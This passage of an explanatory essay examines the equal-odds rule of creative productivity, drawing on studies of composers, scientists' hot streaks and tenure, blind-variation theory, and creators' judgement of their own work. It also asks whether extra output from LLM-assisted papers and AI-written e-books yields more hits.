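Kozbelt used a method that could detect a steady trend, and found that composers' hit ratios rose with age and dipped slightly near the end of life. He studied eighteen composers, whose 6,560 catalogued compositions make up about half of all the classical music that musicians perform. He measured each composer's hit ratio in every five-year period relative to that composer's own record, so that lifelong differences between composers such as Handel and Wagner could not affect the result. Analysed individually, thirteen of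 the eighteen showed a reliable rise and none showed a steady decline. Only Bach and Richard Strauss had no trend with age.

The composers were most productive at about 40, but their hit ratios, the proportion of their music that lasted, peaked at about 53, or at 65 under the strictest definition of a masterpiece.

Apprentice work explains part of the rise, because the catalogues include childhood pieces that hardly anyone performs. When Kozbelt left out roughly the first ten years of each career, age accounted for only a third to a half as much of the variation, but the trend remained. He also found it among Simonton's original ten composers, among the other eight, and when he counted melodies instead of whole works. Kozbelt couldn't say why his results differed so much from Simonton's 1977 results, but the most likely reason is the flaw in Simonton's analysis.

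The composers' fame might also explain the trend. Most of them were celebrated by the age of 50, and performers may have kept playing some late works because of the name on the score. A weaker explanation is that listeners prefer more recent music, since a composer's later works are also more recent. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the composers' lives spanned three centuries.

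Kozbelt's data do support one of Simonton's predictions, that periods with more major works also tend to have more minor ones. The correlation was 0.36 overall and 0.93 for Bach. But Kozbelt points out that this correlation is compatible with a hit ratio that improves with age.

Two other studies of composers count against constant odds of success. Simonton (2000), in *Creative development as acquired expertise*, found that the success of 911 operas by 59 composers followed trends that changed direction over a career. Kozbelt, in *One-Hit Wonders in Classical Music*, compared 89 composers who had one hit with 89 who had several. The one-hit composers peaked earlier, and differences in lifespan, historical period or the age at which they began acquiring expertise didn't explain the earlier peak.

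The timing of scientists' hits looks more random. In *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017), Liu, Wang and colleagues studied about 20,000 scientists and found that a person's most-cited paper was equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence of their papers. The same was true of their second and third most-cited papers, and of the best works of artists and film directors.

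The best works do cluster together, however. A scientist's top two papers were 1.57 times as likely to appear back to back as chance would predict. About 90 per cent of scientists had at least one hot streak, typically lasting about four years, in which their papers did much better than usual although they published no more of them. The hit ratio therefore does change within a career, but at unpredictable times. This is compatible with the equal-odds rule, which denies only a systematic relation with age or output. It isn't compatible with the older idea that each of a person's works has the same probability of success. (The 20,296 scientists in the test of average citations come from the same data, so the two sets of results are not independent.)

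American professors are an exception to the random timing. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) followed 12,611 of them for five years before and after they gained tenure, the permanent post that universities grant or refuse after a trial period. A hit was a paper among the 5 per cent most cited in its subfield and year. The professors' hit ratio was higher before tenure than afterwards, and their most-cited papers tended to come before it. A fall in output can't be the main cause, because publication rates in laboratory fields such as biology and chemistry stayed near their peak. In comparison groups of researchers outside the tenure system, the position of the most-cited paper was random.

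The professors may have changed how they worked, since they also turned to more novel and riskier research after tenure. But selection could produce a similar pattern. Universities grant tenure partly on the strength of hits, so professors who get it are more likely than average to have been lucky beforehand. If every candidate writes 20 papers, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, and universities promote everyone with at least two hits, the promoted group will have a hit ratio of about 14 per cent before tenure and, if nothing about them changes, 10 per cent afterwards.

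### How the three claims stand

The claim that prolific people have the same average hit ratio as everyone else is a good approximation for average citations but a poor one for the most-cited papers. Where it fails in science, prolific researchers usually do better than it predicts, so the studies give little support to the belief that publishing a lot generally means worse work. But they compare people who chose how much to produce, and none separates the effect of writing better papers from the effect of being better known.

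The claim that hit ratios stay level with age has fared worse. Most of the great composers seem to have improved with age, and the early studies that suggested otherwise could not have detected steady improvement. The claim does better in science, where the timing of a person's best paper is usually close to random. But findings on hot streaks and tenure show that a scientist's odds of a hit can vary a good deal between periods.

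The strict equal-odds rule is almost certainly false. The neurosurgeons' hit ratios differed by more than a shared probability could explain, even on the more cautious measure, and a composer whose hit ratio rises with age doesn't have the same odds for every piece.

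## Why the odds might be equal, and whether creators can judge their own work

Simonton originally explained equal odds by proposing that creators can't foresee which of their ideas will succeed. If that is true, choosing carefully helps little, and anyone who wants more hits has to make more attempts. But the hit ratio could also be flat if creators judge their ideas well and discard most of them before anyone else sees them.

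### From a stock of ideas to finished works

In Simonton's account, new ideas are combinations of old ones. A scientist spends years accumulating facts, methods and unsolved problems, and a new idea appears when some of these come together in a way that nobody has tried. Training rules out many combinations in advance, but eventually logic and experience give little further guidance, and the scientist has to try combinations without knowing which will work. The scientist drops most of them and develops the rest into papers. Editors and colleagues then choose among the papers, and later generations choose again among those selected.

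Campbell called this pattern blind variation and selective retention. A search can be blind in his sense without being random. Someone who tries every key on a ring in order is following a plan, but the right key is no more likely to come first than last. Simonton complains in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* that Campbell gave only "connotations" of the word and never a precise definition, which left both sides arguing about different things for fifty years.

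Hambrick summarises the mathematical version of the theory that Simonton published in 1997. A person could in principle form N combinations, but only a fraction s of them are workable, so the person begins a career with a creative potential of m = sN. Some of these workable ideas have yet to occur to the person (x), some are in a notebook awaiting development (y), and some have become finished works (z):

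m = x + y + z

Each year a fraction *a* of the ideas in x moves into the notebook, and the creator finishes a fraction *b* of the ideas already there. Simonton calls *a* the ideation rate and *b* the elaboration rate. If both flows are continuous, the number of works finished per year, *t* years into the career, is

abm/(b − a) × (e^(−at) − e^(−bt))

Output starts at zero because the creator has no ideas to work on yet, rises as ideas accumulate, and falls as the creator's potential runs out. For example, with an initial potential of m = 100, an ideation rate of a = 0.04 and an elaboration rate of b = 0.05, the creator finishes about 1.3 works a year after ten years, 1.6 a year at the peak after 22 years, and 1.3 again after 40. Someone with twice the potential produces twice as much at every stage but peaks at the same time. Doubling both rates brings the peak forward to 11 years. Simonton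 thinks both rates are probably higher in poetry than in novel writing, so poets should peak earlier in their careers.

These equations describe only output. To predict hits, Simonton had to assume the equal-odds rule as well. He also had to either assume that every work contains about the same number of ideas or give a symphony more weight than a song. Nobody can measure m before a career begins, so the model is better at describing careers than at forecasting them.

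### Why blindness would produce a flat ratio

Suppose a composer has 100 finished but unpublished pieces, 10 of which would become hits. If the composer can't tell which ones and publishes 20, they can expect 2 hits. Publishing all 100 would bring 10. The expected hit rate is 10 per cent either way, and it is the same for the first pieces published as for the last.

A composer with 10 hits among their unpublished work, and perfect foresight about which they were, would publish those first. After 20 publications the composer's hit ratio would be 50 per cent, and every further piece would lower it. Among composers with similar unpublished work, those who published more would therefore have lower ratios, and everyone's ratio would fall over time.

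Even if creators can't judge their own work, their odds stay equal only if the average quality of their ideas also stays the same. A composer who couldn't judge their own pieces but learned to write better ones would have a rising hit ratio. Simonton's explanation therefore requires people's ideas to be as good on average at 25 as at 55, and prolific people's ideas to be as good on average as everyone else's.

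In 1997 he argued that an idea must satisfy so many judges, first its creator, then other specialists, and then a wider public, that the process that generates it is "necessarily blind to the ultimate reception". This is a good argument that creators have poor foresight, but not that they have none. A physicist may have no idea what historians will value and still know that a referee would reject a particular experiment.

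### Originality, utility and surprise

Simonton later tried to show that creativity requires blindness by definition. He describes each idea with three numbers between 0 and 1. The first, *p*, is the probability that the person will think of it straight away. The second, *u*, is how useful it turns out to be, and the third, *v*, is how much the person knew about its usefulness beforehand. The idea's creativity is then

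c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

or originality times utility times surprise. If any factor is zero, so is the product. Simonton (2012), in *Assessing Scientific Creativity*, gives the example of a safe made of soap bubbles, which is highly original but has no creativity because it can't protect anything. Reinventing the wheel also scores zero, because everybody already knows about wheels.

Multiplying the three factors makes high creativity rare. An idea that scores 0.9 on all three has a creativity of 0.73, and one that scores 0.5 on all three has only 0.125. If the factors were independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, about 3 per cent of ideas would have a creativity above 0.5, compared with half if creativity were the average of the factors. Simonton concludes that most of a scientist's ideas will be publishable but unexciting.

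The formula gives a reason why hits are rare, but it doesn't imply that the hit ratio is unrelated to output. It also makes blindness part of the definition of creativity, since an idea scores zero if its author fully knew its value in advance. Simonton acknowledges that this can make the theory look like a tautology. Work doesn't have to be surprising for researchers to count it as a hit. A large clinical trial could go exactly as its organisers expected, collect thousands of citations and still score close to zero on Simonton's formula. The definition therefore can't show that scientists are unable to predict their hits.

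### The case for skill

Expertise theorists believe that creators get better at having ideas, choosing between them, or both. The psychologist Anders Ericsson and his colleagues attribute exceptional performance largely to long, deliberate practice. Researchers in this tradition often cite a ten-year rule, that world-class work takes about a decade of intense preparation. As evidence for the rule, Simonton describes John Hayes's study of 76 classical composers, who had typically been composing for ten years before they wrote a masterwork. Kozbelt points out that a composer with no masterworks in the first decade and several in the second does not have a constant hit ratio.

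The psychologist Robert Weisberg argues that outstanding creative work depends on ordinary thinking and deep knowledge of a field. He and Richard Hass studied 2,575 songs by five composers and counted a song as a hit if it appeared on enough albums. According to Pacific Standard's *You Can't Hurry Greatness*, all five composers reached their peak late in their careers. Five composers is a small sample, though, and fame may have helped their late songs, as it may have helped the classical composers.

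Kozbelt argues that the hit ratios of his eighteen classical composers rose because they became better at evaluating their ideas. (In a separate study of Mozart, he found a correlation of 0.91 between age and annual hit ratio.) The ratios alone can't establish that the composers' judgment improved, because better ideas would also have raised the ratios, even with no change in judgment.

Working methods may matter too. The economist David Galenson divides painters into "finders", who plan a picture in advance, revise little and peak early, and "seekers", who revise heavily and peak late. Kozbelt suggests that composers divide in a similar way, with some relying more on having ideas and others on elaborating them. If he is right, an average across all composers could hide a group whose self-criticism makes a large difference.

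Liane Gabora, a psychologist who studies creativity, objects to the comparison between creative thought and evolution that Simonton used for many years. Darwin had to explain how species change when animals don't pass on the traits they acquire during life. In *Why the Creative Process is Not Darwinian* (2013), Gabora argues that creative thought doesn't pose this problem. A composer who improves a melody, for example, can carry the improvement into the next draft.

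Simonton studied the sketches for Picasso's *Guernica* and argued that they did not get steadily closer to the finished painting, which he took as a sign that Picasso was trying things blindly. Gabora replied that an irregular path is not evidence for a Darwinian process. Her objection matters for equal odds because, if improvements accumulate from draft to draft, later attempts are better than earlier ones. The attempts are then neither independent nor equally likely to succeed.

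### How far Simonton has moved

Simonton now accepts much of this criticism. In his 2022 update, he says he was wrong to call the theory Darwinian and to equate blind variation with random variation, since Campbell did neither. He denies that the theory makes expertise unimportant. In his view, experts rely on their knowledge for as long as they can and turn to blind trial when it runs out.

He also treats blindness as a matter of degree. *Honing Theory* (2016) attributes this "partially sighted" version to evidence that people's associations guide the ideas they generate. Simonton defines an idea's sightedness as

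s = p × u × v

A routine solution that comes to mind at once, works perfectly and is known to work has a sightedness of 1 and a creativity of 0. An idea can also have some of both. If a person has an even chance of thinking of it at once and a fair hunch that it will work, and it works perfectly (p = 0.5, v = 0.5, u = 1), its creativity and sightedness are both 0.25. In Simonton's simulation of 10,000 imaginary ideas, the most sighted were the least creative, while the blindest ranged from worthless to brilliant.

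If creators can partly foresee which ideas will succeed, the theory is more believable but no longer explains equal odds. Creators might work on their best prospects first, so that their hit ratios fall as they produce more, or their hunches might improve with experience, so that their ratios rise. Simonton no longer treats the rule as a test of blind variation, but his reason is that creators have already selected the ideas in a symphony or a paper, and the public decides whether the result is a success. He also sees no obvious reason for the rule to hold even for the raw ideas, since extra attempts might bring diminishing returns.

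### What creators know about their own work

Kozbelt (2007), in *A quantitative analysis of Beethoven as self-critic*, tested whether Beethoven could tell his better works from his worse ones. Kozbelt collected every explicit judgement he could find in Beethoven's letters and recorded conversations, covering 70 compositions from all stages of the composer's career and most of the forms he wrote in. He then compared Beethoven's praise and criticism with three later measures of each work's success.

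Beethoven's opinions of his own works agreed with posterity's more often than chance would explain, and his accuracy increased strongly with age. When he compared several masterpieces of the same kind, his preferences mostly matched expert ratings and the number of recordings. They also matched a ranking by "listener-hours", the number of complete recordings multiplied by the length of the piece.

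The study covers only one composer, and only the works he discussed. Some of his comments may date from after the first performances, so he could have been echoing his audiences. His admirers may also have paid special attention to the works he praised. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that creators have no insight into their own work, and the improvement with age fits Kozbelt's explanation for composers' rising hit ratios.

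A study of AI researchers avoids some of these problems because it collected their judgements in advance. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (Su, Collina and colleagues, 2025) surveyed authors at the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning immediately after the submission deadline, before they had seen any reviews. The survey asked everyone with more than one submission to rank their own papers by quality, and 1,342 authors did so. Ranking prevented them from calling all their papers excellent. The researchers later counted the citations that 1,527 of the papers received over 16 months.

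The papers that authors ranked highest among their own received 20 citations on average, twice as many as those they ranked lowest. The gap was twofold among both accepted and rejected papers. A few famous papers inflate these averages, but 16.8 per cent of top-ranked papers had more than 35 citations, compared with 6.8 per cent of bottom-ranked papers. Authors' rankings also predicted citations better than referees' scores did.

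The authors made plenty of mistakes. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 were ranked first by at least one of their authors, but 5 were ranked last by at least one. The 17 is weaker evidence of good judgement than it seems, because an author with two submissions had to rank one of them first, and a paper with several authors had several chances to be ranked first. Researchers may also have publicised their favourites more, which would make their predictions partly self-fulfilling. Su and colleagues found that the results held after they allowed for self-citations and for how early each paper had appeared online, but those checks would miss publicity through talks and social media.

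How well people judge their own work probably varies by field. Simonton's 2012 paper defines an idea's wider creativity as the average score everyone in the field would give it. In fields with strong agreement, such as physics, he expects scientists' opinions of their own ideas to be close to that average. Where there is less agreement, the two can differ greatly. If so, physicists should be able to predict fairly well how colleagues will receive a finished idea, even if they couldn't tell whether it was any good when they first thought of it.

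Beethoven and the machine-learning researchers were judging finished works, and they released many of them despite their doubts. This can be rational, because a paper expected to get half as many citations as its author's best still adds to the author's total, and a composer may need the fee. But judgement can raise the hit ratio only if people act on it by holding work back.

### Two explanations for the same record

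Kozbelt writes that the equal-odds rule seems to imply that creators can't reliably judge their ideas or works, whether finished or in progress. He reports that Simonton argued in 1999 that nothing could raise a creator's hit ratio, which would mean that judgement adds very little.

The other reading is that each creator discards weak ideas before release, and that most creators apply a similar standard. The theory's name is consistent with this, since selective retention requires someone to select. The 1997 model also excludes unworkable combinations from m at the start. In his update, Simonton observes that creators often have to decide what is worth communicating before anyone else can evaluate it. On this reading, judgement would be a large part of why the hit ratio is as high as it is.

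The table shows how the same careers could arise under either reading. Under both, one creator has 100 ideas and releases 20 works, while another has 1,000 ideas and releases 200.

| | No judgement: 100 ideas | No judgement: 1,000 ideas | Good judgement: 100 ideas | Good judgement: 1,000 ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas that would succeed | 10 | 100 | 2.5 | 25 |
| Works released | 20 | 200 | 20 | 200 |
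| Hits | 2 | 20 | 2 | 20 |
| Hit ratio | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Success rate of the discarded ideas, if pursued | 10% | 10% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

Suppose one group of creators can't judge their own work and another group can. Those without judgement have good ideas and choose between them arbitrarily. Those with judgement have ideas that are only a quarter as likely to succeed, but they release 80 per cent of the ones that would succeed and only about 18 per cent of the others. In both groups, a creator who publishes 20 works has 2 hits and one who publishes 200 has 20, so anyone looking at the published works would conclude that equal odds holds.

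The general relationship is simple if we use odds, the number of successes divided by the number of failures:

odds for released works = odds for raw ideas × strength of the filter

The strength of the filter is the share of good ideas that the creator releases divided by the share of bad ideas they release. It is 1 without judgement and about 4.3 for the creators with good judgement, which turns raw odds of 1 to 39 into odds of 1 to 9, or a hit ratio of 10 per cent. The number of ideas doesn't appear in the equation, so prolific and unprolific creators have the same hit ratio if their raw ideas and their filters are equally good.

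Counts of published works measure only the left-hand side of this equation. A larger sample would estimate the product more precisely but still couldn't separate the two factors. Similarly, if a composer's odds double over a career, the raw ideas may have become twice as good or the filter twice as strong.

The second reading does need people to have similar standards. If creators had equally good ideas in equal numbers and differed only in strictness, they would range from perfectionists, with few works and a high hit ratio, to mass producers, with many works and a low one. Shared training and refereeing could keep standards similar, since scientists learn what journals will reject and stop submitting it. This is plausible but unproven. Alternatively, prolific people might have lower standards but better ideas, and the two effects might roughly cancel out.

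The evidence on self-judgement makes the extreme version of the first reading unlikely, because people who can partly rank their finished works can presumably also recognise some of their bad ideas. But it doesn't show how many ideas they discard or how good those ideas were.

### Drafts, notebooks and abandoned projects

To separate the two readings, researchers need a record of what creators rejected. Notebooks and sketches can provide one, and Simonton recommends using them to test his theory. He predicts that creators will generate many more variations than they use and will sometimes return to one they had put aside, and he finds both patterns in the *Guernica* sketches. He says his theory would be false as a general account of exceptional creativity if highly creative people usually got their best ideas at the first attempt.

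Those predictions concern how people generate ideas. A test of judgement would also compare the quality of rejected and chosen ideas. Elizabeth Bishop left more than a dozen heavily corrected drafts of her 19-line poem "One Art". Readers who didn't know which lines she had kept could rate both the kept and rejected lines, and a clear preference for the kept ones would be evidence of a strong filter.

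Simonton warns that single cases can't confirm the theory and calls for a large, representative sample. He also prefers documents to recollections. The surviving evidence contradicts Coleridge's claim, for instance, that "Kubla Khan" came to him complete in an opium dream.

Abandoned projects are harder to assess because nobody knows how they would have turned out. Occasionally someone pursues an idea that another person dropped, or heirs publish pieces that a composer withheld. But these are unlikely to be typical of rejected work, since somebody thought them worth pursuing or publishing.

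An experiment would avoid that problem. Researchers could ask a group of scientists to list all their ideas for the coming year and mark the ones they intended to pursue, then pay other teams to carry out a random selection of the marked and unmarked ideas. If the scientists could not judge their own ideas, the rejected ones would succeed as often as the chosen ones. With a filter as strong as the one in the table, the chosen ideas would succeed 10 per cent of the time and the rejected ones about 0.6 per cent.

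## Does producing more on purpose yield more hits?

The equal-odds rule compares people and periods that happened to differ in output, but advice to produce more is about the extra works a particular person would make. The hit ratio is an average over all of a creator's works. The marginal hit ratio, the number of hits each extra work adds, can be far below that average even in a population that fits the rule perfectly.

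### An average of 10 per cent and a margin of 1 per cent

Imagine two scientists who can estimate how likely each of their ideas is to succeed. Both write up their best ideas first and stop when the next one has less than a 1 per cent chance. One has 20 ideas with at least that chance, spread evenly from 19 per cent down to 1 per cent. The other has 200, spread evenly over the same range. Both sets average 10 per cent, so the first scientist can expect 2 hits and the second 20. Data from several hundred scientists like these would fit the equal odds baseline, with a slope of 0.1.

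The less prolific scientist now hears about the rule and decides to write 40 papers instead of 20. The extra 20 have to come from ideas below the bar, so together they add fewer than 0.2 hits, compared with the 2 predicted by using the line as a forecast. The scientist's hit ratio falls from 10 per cent to about 5.5 per cent at best.

In symbols, let r be this scientist's own hit ratio at output T, so that H = rT. The marginal hit ratio is then

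dH/dT = r + T × dr/dT

The marginal hit ratio is the sum of two terms. The first is the average hit ratio, r. The second is the change in r per extra work, multiplied by the number of works. At the bar, r is 0.10 and the marginal ratio is 0.01, so the second term is −0.09. The equal-odds rule doesn't determine this term, because it compares different scientists rather than the same scientist at different levels of output.

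The second term can be negative even if a scientist doesn't run out of good ideas. A scientist who writes twice as many papers in the same hours has half as long for each, and gets more hits only if each paper keeps more than half its former chance of being one. The term can also be positive, if writing more is good practice. It is zero if the scientist has time to spare, learns nothing from the extra work and can't tell good ideas from bad. Creators who are better at choosing ideas have less to gain from returning to the ones they passed over.

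To measure a marginal ratio directly, somebody has to change how much people produce and then count the hits.

### Asking people for more ideas

Psychologists can easily vary how many ideas people produce, but much of the research behind Osborn's slogan that quantity breeds quality didn't do so. In *Quantity yields quality when it comes to creativity*, Jung, Wertz and colleagues (2015) showed six abstract designs to 246 people aged 16 to 31, who had 45 seconds per design to write down everything it brought to mind. Three judges then gave each person's whole set of answers one creativity score from 1 to 5. The correlation between the number of answers and the score was 0.73, which the researchers took as support for the equal-odds rule.

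A single score for a whole list can't show how the hit ratio changed, because a judge may give a long list a high mark for one striking answer or simply for its length. Results from a questionnaire on real creative accomplishments outside the laboratory correlated only weakly with the number of answers (0.17) and with the score (0.26).

*Not Quite Equal Odds* studied 154 students at Copenhagen Business School. They had three minutes per object to list unusual uses for five objects, such as a brick or a towel, and averaged about nine ideas per object. Judges rated every idea separately. Students with more ideas also tended to have slightly better ones. The correlation between the number of a student's ideas and their average quality was 0.32, while the equal-odds rule implies zero.

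The relationship between the number of ideas and their quality depended on openness to experience, a personality trait covering curiosity and imagination. For a student of average openness, one standard deviation more ideas (4.4 per object) went with about 0.26 standard deviations more quality, which is less than a tenth of a point on the five-point scale. The estimates imply a slope of roughly 0.4 for students well above average in openness and 0.1 for those well below it. The least open students came close to equal odds, while the most open tended to have better ideas when they had more of them. Adding this interaction raised the share of variation in quality that the model explained from only 27 to 29 per cent, so the effect is small, and it comes from one sample.

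Both studies compare people who had the same instructions and the same time. A student who thinks quickly and knows a lot may have more ideas and better ones, and might gain nothing by trying to produce five more. Ability does seem to matter. Forthmann and colleagues tested 331 people whose results fit the chance model, and working memory capacity still accounted for about 21 per cent of the differences in originality that remained after allowing for the number of ideas.

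Experiments that vary the instructions avoid this problem. In *Effects of Quantity and Quality Instructions on Brainstorming* (Paulus, Kohn and Arditti, 2011), people asked for as many ideas as possible produced more ideas, and more good ideas, than people asked for good ones. This supports Osborn, who argued only that a longer list is more likely to contain something good. That can be true even if the extra ideas are good less often than average, as long as some of them are good. But *Not Quite Equal Odds* describes a wider brainstorming literature in which some studies found a positive relationship between quantity and quality, others found none, and a few reported that producing many ideas did harm.

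In a short session, a person's next idea can be better than their average so far, whereas a scientist who has already used their best ideas can expect the next one to be worse. Beaty and Silvia (2012), in *Why Do Ideas Get More Creative Across Time?*, gave 133 young adults ten minutes to list unusual uses for an object and recorded when each idea came. Judges rated later ideas as more creative than earlier ones, with most of the improvement near the start, because people have to get past the obvious answers first. The effect was weaker among more intelligent participants, who had better ideas from the beginning. Ideas came much more slowly after the first minute, so each of the better ones took longer to find.

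These results are hard to apply to research. Nobody has to carry out the ideas for using the brick, so a bad one wastes only a few seconds, whereas a bad research project can waste a year. The judges also reward ideas for being unusual, which is easier to achieve than being right.

### Paying for papers

Governments have changed scientists' output on a much larger scale, though usually not as an experiment. The best-known case is the Australian funding formula that rewarded publication counts. Linda Butler (2003) found that Australia's share of the world's papers rose under the formula, while the citation impact of its research slipped relative to other countries. If she was right, the extra papers had a lower hit ratio than the rest.

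In 2017, Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandström repeated the analysis over a longer period and concluded that the data did not support the claimed decline in impact. (Two of the three also wrote the Swedish study of top-cited papers.) Neither side can settle the question with national averages, because nobody knows what would have happened in Australia without the formula. Scientists may have written more papers for the money, or because universities were expanding and more people had to publish. The average could also have held steady despite many poor extra papers if the rest of Australian science was improving at the same time.

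Cash bonuses provide a sharper comparison, because several countries introduced them at different times. *Changing Incentives to Publish* (Franzoni, Scellato and Stephan, 2011) associated them with a rise of about 46 per cent in submissions to the journal *Science*, but not with a rise in acceptances. If an acceptance counts as a hit, the marginal hit ratio was close to zero. This is a severe test, because *Science* has limited space and rejects most submissions, and some of the rejected papers may have done well elsewhere.

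### When papers become cheaper to write

Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made papers easier to produce for almost everyone. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million papers posted online between January 2018 and June 2024, usually before peer review. They had an LLM rewrite abstracts from before 2023, compared the wording with that of the human originals, and used the differences to flag later abstracts that an LLM had probably helped to write. They then compared each author's output before and after their first flagged paper with the output of similar authors who had no flagged papers.

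Adopters' output rose by 36.2 per cent on arXiv (physics, mathematics, computer science and other fields), 52.9 per cent on bioRxiv (biology) and 59.8 per cent on SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities). The gains were largest for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, at up to 89.3 per cent, which fits the idea that the tools mainly help people write in a second language. However, authors choose when to adopt, and the method dates adoption from the posting of a paper, so someone who starts using an LLM during a busy spell will appear to have become busier because of it. Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim to have shown that LLM use caused the increase.

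An author who writes 36.2 per cent more papers gains hits as long as the average hit ratio falls by less than 27 per cent. But even a small fall in the average can mean that the extra papers produce very few hits. If 100 papers with 10 hits become 136 papers with a hit ratio of 8 per cent, the total rises to about 10.9 hits, so the extra 36 papers add less than one hit, a marginal ratio of 2.5 per cent.

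Kusumegi and colleagues do not report hits in this sense, but they checked which papers had reached a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex prose went with a higher chance of publication among papers with no sign of LLM help, but a lower chance among LLM-assisted papers. Referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a leading machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. This means editors can no longer use polished writing as a rough sign of careful work. It does not show that LLM-assisted papers are worse on average, because the comparisons are within each group.

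Studies that compare average success have not found that it falls sharply with AI use. In *Can GenAI Improve Academic Performance?*, Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch (2025) matched social and behavioural scientists who adopted AI tools with similar ones who did not, and compared how the two groups changed. Adopters published considerably more, in journals with moderately higher impact factors (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles). *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) reports that LLM-assisted papers had fewer total citations, mainly because they were newer. Over equal periods after publication, they had no consistent advantage or disadvantage.

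These results suggest that the extra papers are not much worse than the old ones by ordinary standards, at least where LLMs speed up writing that a scientist would have done anyway. The results are much less informative about outstanding papers, because a journal's impact factor describes the journal rather than the individual article, and average citations can hold steady without any increase in the number of papers that change a field.

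The effect on the margin should also depend on which part of the work LLMs speed up. According to a mathematical model in *The unintended consequences of large language models* (2026), LLMs that help researchers identify their best projects quickly will make them choosier, because their time has become more valuable. If LLMs mostly speed up analysis and writing, as in disciplines that rely on fieldwork, researchers may publish a larger share of what they investigate. Suppose the scientist with the 1 per cent bar thinks a 1 per cent chance of a hit is worth a month's writing. If an LLM cuts the month to a week, a paper with a 0.25 per cent chance takes no more writing time per expected hit than before. Results that would have gone unpublished become papers, and the hit ratio falls even though nobody's ideas or judgement have got worse.

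### Books, where success is easier to count

The clearest measurements of the effect of extra volume come from publishing. In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (2026), Reimers and Waldfogel examined e-books on Amazon, where monthly releases rose from about 100,000 in 2020–22 to more than 300,000 by late 2025. They set out three possible outcomes beforehand. If LLMs simply allowed more attempts of the same quality, the best hundred books each month would be better than before. If LLMs produced only low-quality books, the best hundred would be no different. If volume rose and average quality fell, the effect on the best hundred could go either way.

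They estimated each book's readership from its number of ratings, adjusted for how long it had been on sale. Average quality by this measure fell, most sharply in the categories that grew fastest. The National Bureau of Economic Research circulated the study, and its summary, *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), adds that books ranked below the top 100 in their category and month had improved, while the top 100 showed no significant improvement.

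Whether hits rose with volume therefore depends on how popular a book must be to count as a hit. If it must be at least as popular as the 100th-ranked book in its category and month was before LLMs, the number of hits has stayed at about 100 while releases have tripled. The average hit ratio has thus fallen to about a third of its old level, and the marginal ratio is near zero. If the threshold is the popularity of the old 500th-ranked book, the extra books have brought extra hits.

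The estimated benefit to readers has shrunk over time. The January 2026 version put the long-run gain at a quarter to a half of the value readers get from the market. The NBER summary in May put it at 5 per cent, or about 10 per cent at the peak rate of releases. The revised paper, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), describes the gain as only modest and the extra successes as "modestly used books".

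The revision also attributes most of the readership gap between AI-assisted and other books to differences among authors rather than to the tools. Newcomers who arrived with LLMs mostly write books that few people read, while established authors have released more books overall and at least as many without AI as before. The market's marginal hit ratio is therefore a poor guide to what an established novelist would gain from writing more.

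In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) searched the full text of 14,419 self-published novels for signs of AI. Books with more than a quarter of their text apparently from AI made up 20 per cent of the titles but only 10 per cent of the top-selling 5 per cent, judged by early sales. Their hit ratio was therefore about 2.7 per cent, compared with 6.2 per cent for books with no detectable AI text. Even so, by 2026 the AI-heavy books accounted for 31 per cent of new entries to the top 25 in their genres.

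A top 25 has a fixed number of places, so each book that becomes a hit by entering it displaces another. Chakrabarty and colleagues studied eight genres and found that early revenue per selling book fell in six of them between the 2023 and 2025 releases. Among books with no AI text, it fell in seven. Publishing more may well bring an author more hits without giving readers as a whole many more.

### Did scientific hits rise with volume?

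Scientific output has had a similar surge. Writing for arXiv in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) reports that the site received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in eight years, then roughly doubled again in two. Boboris says that advanced AI tools are helping to drive the increase by making parts of research faster and easier.

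On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month, with no more than three active at once, because its volunteer moderators could not keep up. It called the limit a stopgap. In a 404 Media report, Gault (2026) quotes arXiv's complaint about "thin papers of narrow scope" and about authors who split one study into several articles. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told 404 Media that a fairly small proportion of authors were sending in many poor papers and delaying everyone else's by days or weeks. Besides failing themselves, such papers can use up attention that better papers needed.

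Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap ties the pace of science to how much time volunteers have. Researchers with AI tools and automated laboratories can now get from a question to a result in days, and even rejected submissions count towards their limit. The cap has not yet reversed the rise in submissions. According to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), arXiv received a record 42,152 papers in October. A limit of 24 papers a year affects only the most prolific researchers, and there would have to be many of them for the cap to noticeably reduce the total.

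These figures count attempts. Hits are harder to count, because researchers often define them by rank. If every scientist doubled their output with worthless papers, the number of papers in the top 1 per cent would also double. Raw citation counts also rise with volume, because more papers produce more citations, and LLM-assisted papers tend to have longer reference lists. A convincing answer needs a measure that doesn't rise just because more papers are published, such as the number of drugs that work or long-standing problems solved.

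An individual's hits can also increase without a matching gain for the field. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024, accepted by *Nature*) examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations, or about 1.6 times as many per paper. They mostly used AI as a research method, such as to find patterns in data, rather than as a writing aid. The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but they could not fully establish that AI caused it.

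As a group, AI papers covered a narrower range of topics. Hao and colleagues used a language model to map papers, placing similar ones close together, and measured how far batches of papers spread. Batches of AI papers spread 4.63 per cent less than batches of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI study were also 22 per cent less likely to cite one another, and Hao and colleagues see signs that more researchers were unknowingly doing overlapping work. They attribute the narrowing to AI being easiest to use where data are plentiful. If ten scientists each publish a well-cited paper on the same popular problem, those papers usually count as ten hits, though they may contain only one or two discoveries.

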